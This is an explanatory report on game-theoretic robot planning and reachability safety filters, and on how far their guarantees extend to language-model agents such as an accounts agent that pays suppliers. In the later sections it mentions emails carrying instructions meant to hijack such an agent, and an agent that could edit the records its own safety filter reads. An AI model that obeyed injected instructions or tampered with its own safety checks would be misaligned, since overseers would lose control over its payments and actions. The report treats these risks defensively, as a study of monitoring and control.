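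In *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019) look for feedback strategies. They assume that every player sees the full state, which may not hold at an intersection where another car is out of sight. Their solver, like Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin's later reachability method, solves a series of linear-quadratic approximations of the game. Its computation per round grows with the cube of the number of players and the cube of the number of state variables.

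The solver moves only a small part of the way toward each new solution, because a full step can leave the region where the approximation holds. A solver for a single robot can check whether each step lowered the robot's cost. This check doesn't work in a game, where a step that lowers one player's cost may raise another's, and the solver can fail to converge. If it does converge, it finds an equilibrium of the approximate game, which may not be an equilibrium of the original game.

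The method solved a game simulating an intersection with two cars, a pedestrian and 14 state variables in under a quarter of a second on a 2017 laptop. The team then had a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 2, cross a room where two people were walking. The robot solved a new ten-second game every quarter of a second, taking under 50 milliseconds each time. When one of the people turned sharply right, contrary to the game's prediction, the robot changed its plan and kept its distance. The thesis also mentions a trial on a Boeing test aircraft at a small airport, but gives no results.

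The room test is a demonstration and gives no failure rate. The robot assumed that the people also wanted 1 m of clearance, so its plans relied on them to do some of the avoiding. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues say such plans may be less conservative than those from methods that don't model the interaction as a game.

### Unknown aims and mismatched expectations

At the end of his thesis, Fridovich-Keil lists what is still missing, including several doubts about the game model itself. The solver requires every player's cost function, which a robot in traffic does not have. A game can also have several equilibria, and it is unclear how closely real people's behaviour matches an equilibrium.

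When a robot doesn't know the other players' objectives, the usual approach is to infer them from observed behaviour, a problem called an *inverse game*. The thesis argues that traffic is a favourable case because most drivers want to stay in lane, make progress and avoid collisions, so a robot may only have to learn how they weigh these aims. The standard method searches for the weights whose equilibrium best matches the observed motion, and returns a single set of weights.

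A single estimate of a person's objective can mislead. For example, a car that slows before a junction may be about to turn or may be giving way, and an average of the two describes neither. In *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games*, Liu, Peters and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to sample from a distribution over possible objectives, given what the robot has seen. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) applies the idea to sensor data such as images. According to that paper, an earlier method based on a Kalman filter could represent only distributions with a single peak.

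The robot then has to act on that distribution. In *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023), Peters, Bajcsy, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe a car approaching a jaywalker who may go left or right. A planner that assumes the more likely direction may hit the person, while one that assumes it will never learn the direction has to brake hard. In a contingency game, the car plans one initial path and a separate continuation for each direction, since the person's direction will soon be obvious.

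Peters and colleagues make this tractable with three assumptions. The person acts rationally on one of a short list of possible intents. The robot can estimate the *branching time*, when it will know the person's true intent. The robot's belief stays fixed until then, and afterwards the robot is certain. The plan must use the same controls for every intent up to the branching time. A branching time at the first step gives the gambler's plan, and one at the end gives the hard braking.

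They simulated the jaywalker and a motorway overtaking manoeuvre, each from 70 starting positions and with five levels of noise in the human's behaviour. The contingency planner and the planner that assumed the human's intention would stay unknown both failed in fewer than 1% of runs, but the second was less efficient. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often.

These failure rates are weak evidence about real pedestrians, because Peters and colleagues generated the simulated humans from solutions of the same kind of game, and the robot's list of possible intents always included the true one. When a person wants something that is not on the list, the belief update still divides all the probability among the listed intents, so one of them can look nearly certain. The computation also grows with the number of combinations of the players' intents, and five other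 drivers with three possible intents each make 243 combinations.

A game can have several equilibria, so knowing everyone's objectives is not enough to predict which one they will play. In the merge example, if each driver follows the equilibrium in which they go first, they crash. The same ambiguity appeared in a simulated corridor where three people had to swap places. From 500 random starting guesses, the solver almost always reached one of three patterns, which differed in who made room for whom. In five cases, it found solutions in which people came within half a metre of each other. In Fridovich-Keil's thesis, the robot computes many equilibria from random guesses, weights each by how well it explains the motion so far, and plays its own part in the most likely one. This is only a partial remedy because it assumes that everyone is playing the same equilibrium.

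Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, do not assume that agents know each other's objectives. Each agent estimates what the others want, solves the game defined by those estimates, and plays its own part of the solution. Because the agents may be solving different games, their combined behaviour need not be an equilibrium of any one game. An outside observer infers both what each agent wants and what that agent thinks the others want.

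In an example from Khan and colleagues, two cars get stuck side by side because each is wrong about which lane the other is aiming for. An observer using an ordinary inverse game, which assumes that the drivers know each other's aims, might conclude that both want to stay where they are. The level-2 method can attribute the deadlock to a misunderstanding, but at first it wrongly inferred that each driver expected the other to head for the middle of the road. Khan and colleagues prove that the fitting problem can have several locally best answers, even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Once one car began to change lanes, the method quickly found that car's actual belief about the other. It never fully recovered the other car's belief, because that belief no longer affected how they drove after the cars separated.

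That study uses only synthetic data, and each simulated driver still computes an equilibrium, though of an imagined game. As the thesis says, testing whether people do anything similar requires experiments with people.

### Between an adversary and an equilibrium

Another response is to rely on the equilibrium for only part of the planning period. In *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (2020), a car plans as if other drivers were distracted at first, which is modeled by giving them adversarial costs, and then drove normally. The longer the adversarial phase, the more defensively the car drives. *Back to the Future* (2021) applies this to an oncoming car that steers for a collision until its driver reacts. The robot's car can avoid a crash if the driver reacts after one second, but not after two. The engineer has to choose the length of the adversarial phase, as with the bound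 on the wind, and a real driver may be distracted for longer.

A *belief-space safety filter* instead lets observation decide how much the robot has to guard against. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, studies a car that meets someone crossing the road, either on foot at up to 2 m/s or on a Segway at up to 8 m/s. Once the car is fairly sure that the person is on foot, it no longer has to prepare for 8 m/s. The filter computes the safety value for the physical state $s$ together with the robot's belief $b$:

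$$V(s,b)=\min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{d\in D(s,b)}\,V\big(f(s,u,d),\,b'\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $d$ is the person's action and $b'$ is the robot's belief after seeing it. The set $D(s,b)$ contains every action available to any type of person the robot still considers likely enough. In the example where the robot is unsure whether the person is on foot, the threshold is 0.2. The value therefore accounts for what the robot will learn during the encounter.

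Hu ran 1,000 simulated trials against an opponent trained to cause failures. With the belief-space filter, the car stayed safe in 94.3% of them and finished its task in 99.8%. With a filter trained the same way on the physical state alone, those figures were 77.7% and 37.6%. An exact worst-case filter would not fail from inside its safe set, so the second filter's failures must come from errors in what it learned or from trials that started outside that set. The opponent also learned to deceive the car by moving so that it could not tell which type of person it was facing. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) reports that belief-space filters also reduced needless caution in scenarios drawn from Waymo's driving data.

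The original guarantee for these filters holds only if the person's actions always lie within $D(s,b)$, an assumption Hu calls the Inference Hypothesis. If the robot rules out the Segway too early, the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also requires an exact value function, which nobody can compute for the 18 variables in this example.

Hu replaces both requirements with a statistical test. The robot's inference failed in 475 of 20,000 simulated encounters, and these included 338 of the 438 encounters that ended unsafely. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the inference would hold, and let the filter operate only where the classifier predicted that it would. This excluded about 5% of starts. A new set of 20,000 encounters had 107 failures. By a standard statistical bound, this certifies that at least 99.21% of encounters from permitted starts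 are safe over ten seconds, with less than a one in 100,000 chance that the certificate is wrong.

The certificate covers encounters with one fixed simulated opponent and assumes that the filter's actions do not change how such encounters tend to unfold. Hu acknowledges that this assumption may fail when the car's behaviour strongly influences the other person. Based on experience with earlier simulations, Hu also expects less aggressive opponents to cause no more failures than the one in the test, but the theorem does not cover this.

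## How far the guarantees reach for large learned systems

A reachability guarantee needs six things: a state that sensors can observe, a model of how that state changes, a failure set specified in advance, a bound on disturbances and on what other agents may do, a fallback action that keeps the system safe, and a safety value function that is computed exactly or verified. A small quadrotor in a laboratory comes close enough to meeting all six for the guarantee to be useful.

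A harder case is a language-model agent that reads email, edits files and pays suppliers in a company's accounts department. The comparison that follows is this report's extrapolation from the theory for robots, not a claim by Fridovich-Keil.

### An agent with access to files and payments

For money, the theory carries over almost unchanged. Say the company must keep a floor $F$ in its account to cover payroll. Let $m$ be the balance, $p$ the payments already scheduled, and $b$ the most that anyone else can withdraw before a person next reviews the account. If the fallback is to schedule nothing more, the safety value up to that review is

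$$V(m,p)=m-p-b-F.$$

If the account holds €200,000, with €20,000 in scheduled withdrawals, up to €15,000 in other withdrawals and a floor of €150,000, the value is €15,000. A safety filter built on this formula allows a payment of €10,000 and blocks one of €20,000. All six conditions hold, and the guarantee is the same whether a ten-line script or the largest language model proposes the payments.

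The same filter would allow a €10,000 payment to a fraudster with a convincing invoice, because the failure set contains only shortfalls and this payment doesn't cause one. To rule out fraud, the state would have to record whether each invoice is genuine, which a ledger doesn't do. Confidentiality is even harder to guarantee, because whether a document does harm after it leaves the company depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. Nobody can list those outcomes in advance as a set of states, so the conditions on the state and the failure set aren't met.

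The model of how things change has the same gap. Software engineers can specify exactly how the records change when an agent copies a file or posts a payment. But what happens after the agent sends an email depends on how the recipients respond, and nobody has equations that predict this.

Bounding the disturbance is difficult for a different reason. Wind has a plausible top speed, but an incoming email can contain any text, including instructions written to hijack the agent. Limiting the size of a change to the text doesn't help, because changing one word can reverse a message's effect. The company can instead limit the agent's actions with a cap on payments, a list of approved suppliers and read-only access to most folders. The analysis can then assume that the language model does the worst thing its permissions allow. This has the usual drawback of a generous bound, since tighter permissions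 reduce what the agent can do.

Doing nothing is usually safe in an office, unlike in an aircraft. Engineers can add to this safety by keeping old versions of every file and holding outgoing payments for a day so that someone can cancel them. Neither measure recovers a leaked document, and waiting does harm if payroll is due that night.

The payroll formula for the value function is exact, but anything much richer would need a trained approximation, which may rate an unsafe state as safe. The controller must also have no way around the filter, a condition that robotics seldom has to state. A quadrotor's planner doesn't normally rewrite its own safety code, but an agent with broad file access might edit the supplier list or the record from which the filter reads the balance. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) attach a similar condition to their own proposal, requiring that no unauthorised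 party can remove or alter the filter.

### Conversation as a safety game

Bajcsy and Fisac, who worked on the pedestrian-prediction study with Fridovich-Keil, make the fullest case for extending the method to large learned systems. They argue that most AI safety methods evaluate a model's outputs one at a time, although harm often arises several steps later. In their example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn and is told to take a bowl. The advice is harmless on its own, but the child then puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that accounted for later steps would specify a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

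They also separate a person's values from a person's needs. Values go into the objective, where the system can trade them off against each other. Needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, are hard constraints, and violating one counts as failure. The result is a zero-sum game much like the one behind the belief-space safety filter. The state is $z$, the AI system's internal representation of the interaction, and the system itself estimates the margin to failure. The person may take any action in a set $H(z)$. The designer decides how pessimistic to make that set, and might exclude, for example, actions the person knows are harmful.

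Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem for any such filter. If the monitor correctly judges at the start that the fallback can keep the interaction safe, the filtered system stays out of the failure set, whatever the underlying model proposes and whatever the person does within $H(z)$. But the theorem is about $z$, and the failure set contains only what the AI system itself classes as failures. If the system never registers that the bowl is metal, the theorem can hold even if the microwave catches fire. Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned systems to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which leaves room for rare catastrophes. They are more hopeful about how filters will develop, since a model that understands people and hazards better should also make a better filter.

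In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a safety filter for language-model agents. The filter is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, that reads a text description of the situation, estimates the safety value of a proposed action and replaces the action if the value is too low. They trained it by reinforcement learning on outcomes in a simulator, such as collisions, rather than on labels for dangerous-looking text.

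In one test, the agent steered a simulated car past obstacles by answering multiple-choice questions. When the filter's recovery policy did all the steering, 18.8% of runs failed, compared with 13.2% for a version given the car's exact position and 68.2% for GPT-4o prompted to do the same job. The filter was overconfident and detected only 56% of the proposed actions from which its own recovery policy could not save the car. Pandya and colleagues also tested the usual kind of guardrail, which blocks a bad output and stops. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it blocked an output, whereas a real car would have kept moving.

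The test closest to the accounts agent was a simulated shop, where the agent had to get a cart under 50 dollars by removing at most five items. The filter succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o and two more than the small model before training. Eight carts are too few to separate these results. Removing the five most expensive items also solves the task exactly, because if the total is still too high, no other choice would have worked. For a rule this simple, ordinary code can provide a proof instead of the trained filter's success rate.

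Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, and that each filter enforces one fixed definition of failure. A simulator for the accounts agent would have to include the fraudsters.

### Learning the state and the failure set

Some failures are easy to recognise but nearly impossible to define in terms of positions and speeds. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) consider a robot arm that must lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Nobody has a usable formula for how sweets move inside a soft bag, so their *latent safety filter* learns the state, the dynamics and the failure set from data.

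The method starts with a *world model*, a network trained to compress camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state and to predict how an action will change that state. People label recorded images as spilled or not spilled, and a classifier trained on those labels supplies the margin function. Reinforcement learning then approximates the safety value function over futures that the world model predicts. The recursion has the same form as before, but without a worst-case disturbance.

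Nakamura and colleagues first tried this on a simulated car for which they could compute the true safe set. From 250 starting states that were safe under perfect control, the filter working from images avoided the obstacle in 240, and one given the car's exact position avoided it in 246. For the real arm, they recorded 1,300 trajectories, including 150 deliberate spills. They then trained a lifting policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so that it learned to grab the bag from the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 a single Skittle fell out.

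The same filter prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours but not from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar while the world model mispredicted how they would move. They say the method has no formal assurance, since errors can enter through the world model, the failure classifier and the value function, and nobody has worked out how those errors combine. The filter also protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so its training data must include some failures. Deliberate spills do little harm, but a company can hardly leak its own documents a hundred and fifty times to collect training data for a filter.

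Each latent filter enforces one constraint, but Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train a single filter that takes the constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". This would suit an office, where the rules change from one task to the next. In simulation, on 50 scenes per task, the filter used camera images and cut collisions with the forbidden objects from 76% to 46% in a pick-and-place task and from 84% to 72% in a wiping task. The robot's success rate also fell, from 100% to 40% in pick-and-place and from 62% to about 6% in wiping.

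Poor vision explains only part of this. When Tabbara and colleagues gave the filter the exact position of every object, it still let the robot collide in 46% and 48% of scenes. The filter does respond to the wording, though. In pick-and-place scenes with two objects, the robot touched the forbidden one in 26% of trials and the permitted one in 74%. With objects new to the filter, collisions with the forbidden one rose to 52%. They state that the filter does not guarantee the robot will obey the constraint.

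They also asked whether a vision-language model could define the failure set by classifying scenes according to whether the robot had broken the rule. The most accurate of eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly identified 95.2% of the safe scenes but only 56.4% of the failures, and GPT-5.5 identified 52.8% of the failures. Newer models may do better, but a filter that relied on these classifications would not guard against the failures that the model missed.

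*Conformal prediction* can restore some assurance by using a held-out set of examples to bound how often a learned component will be wrong on new examples of the same kind. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), which shares one filter across several robot bodies, lists projects that recover probabilistic guarantees for learned filters this way. The bound weakens when the new examples differ from the old, as the M&M's did from the Skittles.

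### Guarding only what cannot be undone

A guarantee can be stricter if it covers fewer actions. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) describes a simulated rover that maintains an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole and whose planner is a foundation model. In one mission, a power unit has failed and the spare listed in the inventory turns out to be useless. The only working modules are in units that are still running. Removing a module permanently ruins its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set.

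Their method treats the planner as untrusted. The rover may take a reversible action unless one of the action's preconditions is known to be false. It may take an irreversible action only when measurements have confirmed every precondition, including permission from Earth. The program that enforces these rules keeps its own table of what is true, false or undecided. Only measurements and trusted survey data can change the table, so the planner's assertions and the inventory don't count as evidence. The proof, which makes no assumption about the planner, shows that if the measurements are correct, the table never contains a false entry and the rover never takes an irreversible action on a false precondition.

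Huang and colleagues ran 21,000 trials with correct observations. In some, they corrupted every plan that contained an irreversible action, and in others, every inventory entry was false. The rover took no hazardous action, meaning an irreversible action with a false precondition. For speed, these trials used a conventional search planner with injected faults. The foundation model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, planned 58 runs in a full physics simulation, again with no hazardous action. In those runs, the program withheld all 23 proposals for an irreversible action with an unconfirmed precondition. The model made 19 of these proposals on its own, and the experimenters inserted the other 4.

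A rule that let any action proceed unless a precondition was known to be false led to a hazardous action in about 7% of trials. A rule that required confirmation before every action, reversible or not, led to none, but it was slower. Its typical run took 1.5 times as long as the fastest on the same mission, compared with 1.1 times for the mixed rule. Safety therefore depended entirely on the rule for irreversible actions, and the looser rule for reversible ones saved time without reducing safety.

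The theorem no longer applies once observations can be wrong. Huang and colleagues flipped sensor readings at random and found no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%. They found 2 in 1,000 trials at 5% and 4 in 1,000 at 10%. The measured error rate on the simulated rover was 0.72%. This margin is reassuring for a rover, where most wrong readings don't concern an irreversible action. It is much less reassuring for an office, where a fraudster would choose which reading to falsify, because the trials drew each error independently.

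The guarantee also depends on how actions are classified. Picking up and putting down objects counted as reversible, yet in five runs an item ended up on the ground, where the rover could not retrieve it. None of these runs counted as hazardous, because the theorem covers only actions listed as irreversible.

This design transfers to the accounts agent more directly than any other work described here. Drafting an invoice or editing a versioned file would be reversible. Releasing a payment would require confirmed bank details, proof of delivery and a manager's approval, all verified independently of the language model's output. The rule checks one action at a time and has no value function, so it is not reachability analysis. A series of individually valid payments could still empty the account, so the company would also need the payroll filter.

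### Whether the model and the specification can be good enough

The broadest proposal of this kind is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It proposes giving AI systems three components: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Reachability analysis has the same structure, with the dynamics and disturbance bound as the world model and the failure set as the specification.

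Andrew Dickson disputed the programme the same year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argues that a proof covers only its model, and that for the threats that worry people most, neither the models nor the measurements they need are likely to be good enough. The original proposal contains a partial answer. A world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the setting require, and it can represent its own uncertainty.

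The lunar rover supports that answer for cases where someone can list the irreversible actions and measure their preconditions. Its guarantee is what Bajcsy and Fisac call an if-then certificate, meaning the rover can fail only if a stated assumption is false. Dickson's objection is stronger for harms that depend on what people do. The accounts agent can have a proof that it will never miss payroll, but a proof that it will never help a fraudster would need a model of fraudsters. Better AI may well make such models more accurate and proofs easier to find. The models would still need checking against the world, and a worst-case guarantee fails if the model omits even one tactic that someone uses.

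### Cars that coordinate in words

*UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025), which Fridovich-Keil co-authored, is his closest work to large models, and it does not use reachability analysis. It describes simulated cars that coordinate in natural language, as in his October 2026 article with Bhatt and Li. Every car broadcasts its position and velocity. A car trying to merge then contacts only the cars within 50 metres that are moving toward its target position. They reply with short text messages about what they can see and how confident they are. When two cars report the same object, the system keeps the more confident report, and GPT-4o chooses a manoeuvre such as waiting or merging.

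The driving score, which combines progress, rule-following and comfort, rose from 48.9% without communication to 80.3%. Most of the gain came from weighing reports by confidence. Cars that broadcast everything scored 52.4% without this weighing and 78.8% with it. Choosing whom to contact mainly reduced the data sent, from 89 to 33 kilobytes.

UNCAP's only formal guarantee is a bound, from conformal prediction, on the chance that the system misidentifies an object, for example by mistaking a truck for a car. Even this bound is questionable, because the standard theorem requires the engineer to fix the error rate in advance, while UNCAP sets a separate rate for each detection after seeing it, so that exactly one label remains. UNCAP also discards any message that does not make GPT-4o more confident in its plan. Bhatt and colleagues present this check as a safeguard, but a message can make a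 model more confident in a bad plan.

The method does not bound the probability of a collision. The 80.3% is measured performance on four simulated road layouts, and Bhatt and colleagues leave human drivers, lost messages and real sensors to future work.
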